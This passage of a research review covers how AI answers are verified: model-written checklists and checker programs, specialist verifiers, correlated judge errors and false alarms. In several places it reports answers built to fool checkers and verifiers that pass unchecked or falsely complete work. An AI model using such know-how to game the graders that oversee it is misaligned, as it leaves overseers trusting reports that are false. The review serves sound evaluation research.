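1. The model reads the task material and lists what a valid answer must satisfy. The prompt tells it not to solve the task, and to give the basis for each item in the material.
2. A second prompt asks for the same list but also shows ten examples from other tasks, as a guide to style and detail. For complex tasks it requests 10 to 20 precise items.
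3. A fixed procedure merges the two lists and removes duplicates.
4. The model writes its answer with the list in the prompt. Where the list and the material conflict, the material takes priority.
5. A checker goes through the items one by one. To pass an item, it must quote or closely paraphrase the part of the answer that satisfies it.
6. The model repairs the items that failed.

The model never sees the benchmark's own requirements for the task, but it can find most of them in the material. Of the behavioural requirements, 71.6% appear explicitly in the material, 21.1% follow from a validation procedure or a template, and 2.8% come from worked examples and repeated conventions. In total, 95.5% have a traceable basis. Only 0.4% have no basis in the material, and the rest are too brief to judge.

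| Model | Unaided | With the list | With the list, check and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.55% | 26.09% | 28.14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.14% | 18.38% | 22.31% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.14% | 17.41% | 19.42% |

*Share of CL-bench tasks solved.*

Three annotators, who did not know which method had produced which answer, reviewed 100 tasks that GPT-5.1 had failed unaided and passed with the full method. They confirmed the change in 92.

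Twelve earlier methods helped GPT-5.1 much less, with scores between 19.00% and 23.33%. Seven of them retrieve or reorganise the material. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these seven select passages relevant to the question and so lose rules about the form of the answer, such as the one on the warning flag.

Three of the other methods also have the model write its own criteria, yet they scored 20.33% to 23.00%. In the lowest-scoring one, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, the model derives a checklist from the task and its material, then answers with the checklist in view. Their own list, written without examples, works in much the same way but scored 25.01%. Either the wording of the prompt matters a great deal or the difference is partly chance.

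The differences between the twelve scores may be due to chance. CL-bench has 1,899 tasks, but each score matches a whole number of tasks out of 300, which suggests that these methods ran on a sample. A score of 21% on 300 tasks has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points either way. The results are therefore decent evidence that none of the twelve methods brings a large gain, but they are too imprecise to rank the methods.

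The lists also vary in precision. They fully covered 60.8% of the benchmark's unambiguous requirements and partly covered 33.4%. An item such as "log all sequence gaps" counts as partial coverage because it doesn't name the required flag. GPT-5.1 met 88.8% of the fully covered requirements, 75.2% of the partly covered ones and 48.7% of those its list missed.

Most of the requirements still unmet were on the model's list, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main problem is now carrying out the list. But the coverage and pass rates together imply that the list only partly covered about 55% of these unmet requirements. In many cases the item may have been too vague to expose the fault.

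### Requirements that the task does not state

Lists do much worse when the model has to infer the requirements. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts who had not seen the answers write a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each request. Judge models then picked the better answer in each pair. GPT-5.1 was right 51.5% of the time with no list, 54.6% with a list it wrote itself and 82.9% with the experts' list. For all seven judge models, the experts' list beat the model's own by 22 to 28 percentage points.

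Sampling more lists did not close this gap. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with four lists and 46.8% with 32.

In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts any SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, another database system, and handles "all the cases". The experts' list requires the answer to admit that this is unrealistic and say which cases it covers. The model's list requires particular software libraries and coverage of "all cases". The judge using the model's list preferred an answer that falsely claimed to be complete.

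Five methods of generating lists recovered 26.3% to 53.8% of the experts' criteria, and 54.1% to 76.2% of the generated items matched no expert criterion. The second range overstates the error because some methods produced about 15 items per request, while the experts usually wrote four to six, so many of the extra items would go unmatched even if they were sensible.

The contrast with CL-bench is probably because a CL-bench prompt often includes a manual that states the requirements, while a RubricBench request is usually short and leaves them to common sense or expertise. Zhang and colleagues also selected pairs in which the worse answer looked better, so a poor list does more harm. A list drawn from the task should therefore work well when the task includes a long rulebook, and badly at catching missing baselines in a research paper. Too many items can also cause false alarms, as with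 the generated clinical checklist that flagged half of the clean notes.

*Rubricon* (2026) describes a way to find items missing from a list. A model writes an answer that satisfies every item, a reviewer notes what the answer still lacks, and another prompt turns the valid gaps into new items. This prompt excludes gaps that matter to only one way of solving the problem, since a different valid solution wouldn't need to fill them.

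### Whether task lists make categories unnecessary

On CL-bench, a final checklist drawn from the task works better than a generic one. With checking and repair, GPT-5.1 scored 26.67% using a task list written without examples, 24.00% using the generic list and 22.00% using a list from a different task. These figures look like results from 300 tasks, so the gap between the first two would be only eight tasks.

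A model still writes a better list when it knows what kinds of requirement to look for. Zhong and colleagues prompt the model to look for required fields, edge cases, sequence, exclusions and rules on completeness, which is in effect one category list for all tasks. Adding examples from other tasks raised the score from 26.67% to 28.14%. In RubricBench, the method that recovered the most expert criteria was also the one that started from general criteria chosen by people. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that a small model wrote lists closer to human ones when given human lists for similar questions, and that randomly chosen examples helped less.

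Categories therefore seem most useful as a guide for writing a list of checks specific to the task. This doesn't require a correct category label, because the model can look for every kind of requirement and keep those that apply.

### Programs written by a model

A model can also turn the requirements into code. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the instructions and software environment for each task and had them write a program that passes or fails any proposed solution. The 222 tasks came from six existing benchmarks. The program checks function calls in 95 tasks, actions in a simulated environment such as a shop's database in 80, and a software fix in 47.

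The researchers then ran each program on hidden solutions, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid in all. The valid ones included different routes to the same result, and some of the invalid ones were attempts to trick the program. If $a$ is the percentage of valid solutions that a model's programs accept and $r$ the percentage of invalid ones that they reject, both averaged over tasks, the model's score is

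$$a + r - 100 .$$

A perfect set of programs scores 100. Programs that reject everything score 0, because $a$ is 0 and $r$ is 100.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 22.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

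*The three highest scores, the lowest, and GPT-5.1 for comparison.*

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. On average, they accepted 79.2% of valid function calls, 40.2% of valid software fixes and 27.7% of valid actions in an environment. Results also depended on the software around the model. The best result, 66.2, came from Claude Opus 4.8 working in Anthropic's own coding agent.

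Programs that rejected every solution they checked caused 88% to 96% of wrong rejections for the nine models that Yin and colleagues examined in detail. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the programs failed this way.

The researchers traced 16 of Astra's faulty programs to conditions that the task did not impose:

- Five accepted a value in only some of the permitted forms, such as a currency written as a standard code.
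- Three rejected actions that the customer was allowed to take.
- Three blocked changes to source files that a valid fix could edit.
- Three used an incomplete list of words for a category.
- Two left a permitted lookup off the list of allowed tools.

Yin and colleagues chose these programs to explain known failures, so the counts don't show how common each error is.

One of the incomplete word lists was in a program written for an online shop task. A customer wants to remove three office items from an order and keep the hiking gear, or change the delivery address if the shop can't cancel part of an order. The program identified the order by counting its office items, which were a mechanical keyboard, headphones and an office chair. Its word list included "keyboard", "chair" and "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine valid test cases.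 Programs by Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 accepted all nine and rejected eight invalid ones.

Astra had tested its programs without exposing the errors. For eight of the 16, every valid solution it tried happened to satisfy the unnecessary condition. One of these programs rejected any fix that touched a file named `__init__.py`, but Astra tested it with a fix that edited a different file. For the other eight, including the one with the missing headphones, Astra never saw a valid solution pass and acknowledged this in its final message. Each task allowed only 20 runs of the environment, and at high reasoning effort Astra often used all of them.

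### A model to read and a function to check

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images, and they separate checks that depend on meaning from checks that a program can do easily. For example, a program can easily count to three, but deciding whether headphones are an office item depends on meaning, which a fixed list of words handles badly.

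Several strong models propose criteria for each question, and another step merges them into one list. About 61% of the criteria have a definite target, such as a number, a time or a label. For these, a model extracts the relevant value from the answer without seeing the target, and a fixed function compares the two. There are six of these functions, for text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes drawn on an image and points on an image. The function for expressions accepts 2/3 when the target is 4/6. A judge model scores the criteria that need interpretation.

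The model must extract a value rather than return a verdict. If it could return "true" for "the answer correctly describes the man's hat", the function would have nothing left to check.

One question shows a diagram of a power plant and asks which component uses coal and water to make steam. The answer is the boiler. A long response describes "the main heat exchange vessel" but never names the component. The extracting model finds no name, so the function gives no credit, but a judge model gives the same response full credit because the description fits a boiler.

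Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches on answers built to fail:

| Checking method | No final answer | Designed to fool the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model only | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| Extraction and function, target hidden | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Extraction and function, target visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |

*Share of failed criteria that wrongly received credit. In the last two rows, a judge model still scores the criteria that need interpretation.*

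Hiding the target matters because a model that can see the right value may report it even when the answer doesn't contain it. On ordinary answers, accuracy was almost the same with the functions (95.0%) as without them (95.3%). On answers designed to fool the checker, criteria with a function wrongly received credit more often (21.4%) than those left to a judge (13.7%), so the reading step is still a weak point.

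Training with the full system raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on the final answer alone, depending on the training data. The system also uses more criteria and a different way of combining scores, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the functions.

In training, the targets come from known answers. A verifier checking a new answer has no answer key, but it can take some targets from the task. For the peanut-free pie, a model could extract a preparation time of 5 minutes from the recipe, and a function could test whether 5 is less than 5. That would catch the boundary error, as long as the model had copied the limit as "less than 5" rather than "at most 5".

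### Coverage, cost and ease of audit

| | Category list | Task list | Generated program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Common kinds of requirement, without the task's own details | Most requirements that the material states, though often vaguely; few that it leaves unstated | Requirements that code can settle, with a risk of excluding valid alternatives |
| **Cost** | Low, because people write it once | Higher, because each task needs a new list | High to write and test, low to run again |
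| **Ease of audit** | One review serves many tasks | Each list needs its own review | Anyone can rerun it, but finding its errors takes test cases |

With GPT-5.1, the full task-list method generated nearly five times as many tokens as a direct answer and took about three times as long. That may be worthwhile for a single task governed by a long manual. A program makes more sense when the same rules apply to thousands of cases, such as an airline's cancellations, because the work of writing and testing it is spread over all of them.

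Task lists are easier to audit if each item shows where it came from. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) requires every item to quote the task word for word, links some items to checks that a program can run, and finalizes the list before anyone sees an agent's work. A reader can then confirm each item quickly, but must still read the whole task to find requirements that the list omits.

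Reading a program is a poor way to audit it, even when a person wrote the program. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of defects in the original benchmarks. In 35 of those, the checking code counted skipped tests as passes. Running a program on solutions already known to be right or wrong is more reliable, and a single valid order would have exposed the missing headphones.

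## How specialist verifiers go wrong

A verifier can pass a faulty answer or reject a sound one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers used in training, found that which error a verifier tends to make depends on what it checks and who built it. The generated program that didn't recognise the word "headphones" rejected valid orders. Trained verifiers can also reject a right answer when it takes a form they don't recognise.

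### Right answers in an unfamiliar form

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine general models with six specialist verifiers trained to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. The test used 3,989 hard questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a long response from one model. Human experts judged 45% of the responses correct. Because the verifiers saw the reference answer, their job was easier than that of ContextGuard's checkers, which first have to find the requirement.

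The highest accuracy of any specialist was 96.48%, which xVerify-9B reached in chemistry when it was given only the final answer and could write at most eight tokens. The table compares xVerify-9B with the best general model when both were given the full response and had enough tokens to reason.

| Subject | xVerify-9B, accuracy | xVerify-9B, right answers accepted | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, right answers accepted |
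|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.78% | 64.92% | 85.39% | 80.11% |
| Chemistry | 96.18% | 96.50% | 92.61% | 95.92% |
| Biology | 89.96% | 92.86% | 84.34% | 92.86% |
| Physics | 93.98% | 94.86% | 96.99% | 98.52% |
| All | 90.86% | 88.66% | 91.11% | 93.68% |

xVerify-9B, a specialist verifier, rejected about a third of the right answers in mathematics, and the true share may be higher. The published acceptance rates for the smallest and largest xVerify models are exactly swapped between two test conditions, which suggests a copying error. xVerify-9B may have accepted only 54% of the right answers in mathematics.

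Li and colleagues attribute such rejections to strictness about how an answer is expressed. Chemistry has fairly few equivalent names for a substance, such as "NaCl" and "sodium chloride", while a mathematical answer can be written in infinitely many ways. A verifier that has learned to match expressions may not treat $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}/2$ as equal.

Training did help overall. Every general model except Qwen3-14B scored below 86% in this condition, including several much larger than xVerify-9B. One specialist, general-verify, was too lenient. It accepted 93.03% of right answers, but its accuracy was only 79.01% because it also accepted many wrong ones.

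Some verifiers were also sensitive to the test format. Two specialists gave no valid verdicts when limited to eight tokens, because they write out their reasoning first. The general model Qwen2.5-7B accepted 91.99% of correct mathematical answers under the eight-token limit but 47.51% without it. Format affected xVerify-9B, the best specialist, less than it affected some general models. Its overall accuracy stayed between about 89% and 91% in the conditions with published figures.

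### Evidence that a verifier cannot see

A verifier may know what to check but lack access to the evidence. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues studied this in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), using 24 investment-banking tasks in which an agent produced spreadsheets, presentations and other files. Two bankers judged each of 2,464 yes-or-no criteria. They agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

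The researchers ran four verifiers on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. AutoRubric reads the log of the agent's actions but can't open the files. Archipelago reads text extracted from the files. Agent-as-a-Judge inspects files through a fixed sequence of steps. Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, works inside the agent's software environment and chooses its steps as it goes.

| What the verifier must do | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
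|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a stated value | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Recalculate a figure | 7.0% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 11.8% |
| Apply accounting conventions | 10.9% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| Trace a value across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Judge layout and appearance | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |

*Share of wrong verdicts, for five of the nine skills in the study.*

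All four verifiers had trouble tracing values from one place to another, even the two that could open the files, so file access alone doesn't solve the problem. The flood plan's grid gate requires a similar skill.

Access mattered more on a second set of 396 criteria for personal-assistant tasks. Archipelago gave the wrong verdict on 21.8% of the criteria and Gandalf on 5.3%. Extracted text may show what a document contains but not whether the agent sent a message or made a booking.

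Dücker and colleagues also tested something close to the criteria that ContextGuard adds to its audit. They gave Gandalf the same file of banking conventions and inspection rules for every task. With the file, Gandalf marked criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. It found slightly more real faults but also raised more false alarms, and F1 did not clearly change. Many of the criteria already stated the value to look for, so general advice could add little. The result may differ where a criterion doesn't state the convention.

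### Choosing the wrong check

If each verifier suits one kind of answer, a system needs a way to match answers to verifiers. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, built a simple router for mathematical answers. It sorts answers by form, such as plain numbers or fractions, and uses the verifier that was most accurate on that form. The candidates were a trained model, CompassVerifier-3B, and several programs that compare text or numbers.

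| Form of answer | Exact text match | Looser text match | Number comparison | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small number | 76.3% | 77.0% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Number with a unit in words | 60.3% | 60.3% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Fraction | 72.0% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| Square root | 89.0% | 96.8% | 91.7% | 96.8% |
| Answer ending in a full stop | 83.8% | 83.8% | 75.0% | 86.7% |

*Accuracy against human labels, for five of the nine forms.*

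The number checker is nearly perfect on small numbers but is the worst choice for an answer that ends in a full stop. A router that ignored the full stop and sent answers like "12." to the number checker would be nearly 12 points less accurate on them than the trained model.

The router reached 97.1% accuracy overall, but Xin used the same human labels to choose the verifier for each form and to measure the router's accuracy. Picking the highest of several scores favours verifiers that were lucky on those answers. The risk is small where one verifier leads by 20 points, but larger for answers ending in a full stop, where the trained model leads by about three points on only 136 answers. A fair test would use one set of answers to choose the verifiers and another to measure their accuracy.

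The 97.1% also covers only 3,088 of the 5,556 labelled answers, while the looser text match scored 89.5% on all 5,556. The two scores cover different sets of answers, so comparing them doesn't show how much the router adds. The trained model judged a subset weighted towards answers on which the programs disagreed, which may have lowered its scores in the table.

Choosing which verifier to run is easy here because the form is visible in the answer. But deciding whether a task involves gates or exceptions requires reading the whole task. ContextGuard relied on the benchmark's labels to decide this, and one label prevented the procedure checker from running on the flood plan.

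### Checks that miss the same faults

How much a second verifier helps depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose 1,000 answers each have a fault, and each verifier misses 20% of them. The first lets 200 faults through. If the misses are independent, the second verifier misses 20% of those 200, leaving 40. If both verifiers miss exactly the same faults, all 200 remain.

Most real pairs lie between these extremes. If each check misses a share $m$ of the faults and the correlation between their misses is $\varphi$, both miss a share

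$$m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m) .$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models from seven families. At that correlation, about 103 of the 1,000 faults would get past both checks, more than twice as many as if the checks missed faults independently.

Kohli's models had to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from or contradicts it. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\varphi$, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

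$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi},$$

which gives 2.18 for the nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with most of 100 human readers, and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. Some of the shared errors may therefore reflect unclear sentences. But the panel was worth only about two votes on a separate task of choosing the better of two answers as well.

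A simulation in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows how little a verifier can add when it shares the failures of the models it checks. In 10% of cases, something causes most of the models to fail, and the verifier always fails too. It errs in 2% of the other cases. Checking everything then leaves an error rate of

$$0.10\times 1 + 0.90\times 0.02 = 11.8\% ,$$

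slightly worse than the 11.57% from the models' majority vote with no verifier. In a version without shared failures, checking only the closest votes cut the error rate from 1.96% to 0.47%.

Adding more critics of the same kind can't remove the errors they all miss. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) expresses this as a minimum error rate. If 10% of answers are faulty and all the critics miss the same fifth of them, at least 2% of answers will still be faulty however many critics read them.

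Roh and Han (2026), in *CoVeR*, give a concrete reason why two quite different checks can fail together. Their search agent collects evidence for questions that need facts from several pages, and a trained verifier decides when it has enough. A much cheaper check measures how closely the collected sentences resemble the claims the answer needs. It turns each claim $c_j$ and sentence $s$ into lists of numbers, compares them by cosine similarity, and scores the least-covered claim:

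$$\max_j \left(1-\max_s \cos(c_j,s)\right).$$

A high score means that no sentence resembles one of the claims, so the search is probably incomplete.

Roh and Han tested whether this score could detect when the verifier had stopped the search too soon. They measured how often the score ranked a mistaken stop above a correct one, where guessing would give 0.5. It scored 0.39, but with so few mistaken stops, that isn't clearly different from guessing. The score probably misses these mistakes because it and the verifier both respond to similarity. Both can treat a page about the wrong person with a similar name as the missing evidence.

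The low-compute check did correct a different verifier, an off-the-shelf model that judges whether one text supports another. On the HotpotQA question set, it blocked some of that model's premature stops and raised the share of right answers from 23.3% to 26.0%. The two checks fail in different cases, so one can make up for the other.

Errors can also repeat when a single verifier checks several answers. Xin had a small model answer each of about 25,000 maths problems eight times. The verifier's errors within a group of eight had a correlation of 0.530, so by the same formula the group carried only as much information as 1.70 independent answers. The correlation was near zero for answers with units but 0.685 for square roots. A verifier that can't parse a square root in one answer will usually fail on the other seven answers to that problem. Some of the correlation may come from the problem's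 difficulty, which Xin did not separate from the answer's form.

Shared errors can occur even between ordinary programs, without the self-correction blind spot. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs that calculated the same seven figures from a satellite catalogue. They used different programming languages and data structures and agreed on every figure. Three figures were wrong, one more than four times too high, because both programs used the same misread definitions of the catalogue's status codes. The correction contained misreadings of two more codes, which a line-by-line reading of the source eventually revealed.

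A second check is more useful if it brings new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can catch errors in its own answers by looking up a disputed claim, recalculating a value or comparing several attempts. Using a different model for the second check helps less reliably. In Song's study of planted errors, the findings of two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, and those of reviews by different models still overlapped by 37% to 46%.

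### Passes that checked nothing

A verifier that examined nothing can also report no faults. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a set of automatic checks that could block the release of new software. In one run they passed the software in 48 seconds, although one group had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of its eight. Nobody noticed the fault for about two weeks.

A database had not started properly, so every check that needed it failed to run. The software recorded those checks as unavailable and left them out of the results. It then counted violations among the checks that had finished, found none, and allowed the release. A second rule would have blocked the release if a check had returned "false", but the checks that hadn't run returned no result, so that rule also let the release through.

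Jeon repaired this by adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release as a violation does. The system now works out from the definitions how many checks there should be. If $N$ is that number, $n$ the number that ran and $v$ the number of violations, it passes the software only when

$$n=N \quad\text{and}\quad v=0 .$$

It also prints $n$ and $N$, so readers can see how much it checked. The next run failed, with the same six of eight checks that had been passing for two weeks.

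A verifier can wrongly pass a case when no check has run. A test for this fault supplies a case in which no check can run and confirms that the system does not pass it. Of 11 tests written for the repaired rule, six failed on the old code. Jeon later found the same fault in one of his own tools, whose code he had read several times without noticing it. The tool reported success after skipping the only file it received.

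This was ordinary software, but language model verifiers can fail in the same way. ContextGuard accepts a draft unchanged if its fix set is empty, which might mean that the checks found nothing wrong, or that a checker misread its instructions and examined only the format. ContextGuard's format and procedure checkers list the requirements a draft satisfies, which gives some record of what they examined. But they have no expected number of requirements to compare against, so a short list can look complete. Listing the task's requirements before the review would supply $N$.

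Agents can also fail to use a verifier when calling it is optional. In a pilot on 31 problems, *When Tools Lie* (2026) found that optional checks worked well when agents called them, and suggested that the main limit was that agents called them too rarely. But the agents may have called them mostly when the error was already obvious, which would make the checks look better than they are.

Counting the checks doesn't show that they are any good. Jeon reports that after the repair, one detector in the system was still working by a margin of just 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped detecting anything, the software would still have passed, because the check would have run.

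### False alarms across many checks

The fuller the list of checks, the more chances there are for a false alarm. If an answer meets all of its requirements and each of 20 independent checks has a 3% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one check reports a fault is

$$1-0.97^{20} \approx 46\% .$$

To bring this down to 5%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%.

If every flagged answer is revised, and each revision has a 2% chance of breaking each requirement, about a third of the flagged answers would fail. The checks would spoil roughly 15% of the perfect answers, so a model that gets 80% of its answers right would lose 12 percentage points.

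Real false-alarm rates can be much higher than 3%. On the banking tasks, Gandalf wrongly rejected an average of 111.3 of the 1,633 criteria that the agent had met, or 6.8%. At that rate, 20 independent checks would flag about 76% of perfect answers. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol in Gandalf added 155 wrong rejections, raising the rate to about 16%. The two versions' F1 scores were too close to separate because the GPT version also missed fewer real faults, so F1 alone is a poor guide to how often a verifier will wrongly flag good work.

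These calculations assume independent false alarms. If all 20 checks raised their false alarms on the same answers, they would flag only 3% of perfect answers, though all 20 would flag each of those answers. The false alarms of real checks probably overlap partly. This overlap reduces the number of good answers that a system sends for revision, although overlap is harmful when checks miss the same faults.

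Requiring a second check to confirm each fault would reduce false alarms but also let more real faults through. If the two checks for each requirement are independent, the 3% false-alarm rate falls to 0.09%, and only about 1.8% of perfect answers get flagged. But if each check finds 80% of real faults, both find only 64% of them. Repeating a general review is less promising. In an earlier experiment by Song, a second round of review produced 62% more false findings and did not find more of the planted errors.

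### Checking only where it may help

One way to limit both false alarms and cost is to leave some answers unchecked. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, tried this on questions about company financial reports, using six models. A router chose one of three treatments for each answer:

- **No check.** The answer stands.
- **A light check.** The model keeps the answer unless it sees an obvious slip, such as a wrongly copied value.
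- **A full check.** The model solves the problem again without seeing the answer, a calculator does the arithmetic, and the system compares the two results.

The router checks for signs of error, such as an answer that isn't a percentage when the question asks for one. Jenq and Shen trained it to pick the treatment with the highest value of $c-\lambda C$, where $c$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, $C$ is the number of tokens used, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token.

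For all six models, the router was nearly as accurate as always running the full check and used fewer tokens. The reduction varied with the model and the value of $\lambda$, and the paper gives no single percentage. In some settings the router matched or beat the full check, perhaps because it left alone right answers that the full check would have changed. Hiding the first answer during the full check stops the model from copying it, but the same model may still choose the wrong denominator both times.

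Jenq and Shen trained their routers on one set of questions and tested them on 1,147 others, which avoids the main flaw in Xin's test. But they tried 26 values of $\lambda$ with four types of router for each model, then drew their cost curves through the best results on the test questions. The curves are therefore somewhat optimistic, because a user would have to choose one router in advance.

CoVeR gives clearer figures for how many verifier calls an agent can skip. In one example, the agent had to find out which of two films had the director who died earlier. After each of the first two searches, it still lacked evidence of who directed one of the films. The score for missing evidence was 0.18, above the threshold of 0.16, so the agent kept searching without calling the verifier. The third search found the director, the score fell to 0.13, and the verifier confirmed that the evidence was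 complete. Over two sets of 1,000 questions, this method cut verifier calls by 62.2% and 67.8%, and the share of right answers changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Skipping a call is fairly safe in this design because it can only prolong the search, and the verifier still has to approve any early stop.

Running each check separately can waste money too. When Gandalf judged 16 banking criteria per session, its F1 score was 0.880 and all 24 tasks cost $25.72. With four criteria per session, the score was 0.870 and the cost rose to $71.85. Fox and colleagues found that separate verdicts on each fact helped a great deal with clinical notes, but their judges looked for missing facts and mostly ran without reasoning. Gandalf checked criteria that experts had already written, and it could reuse the files it had opened.
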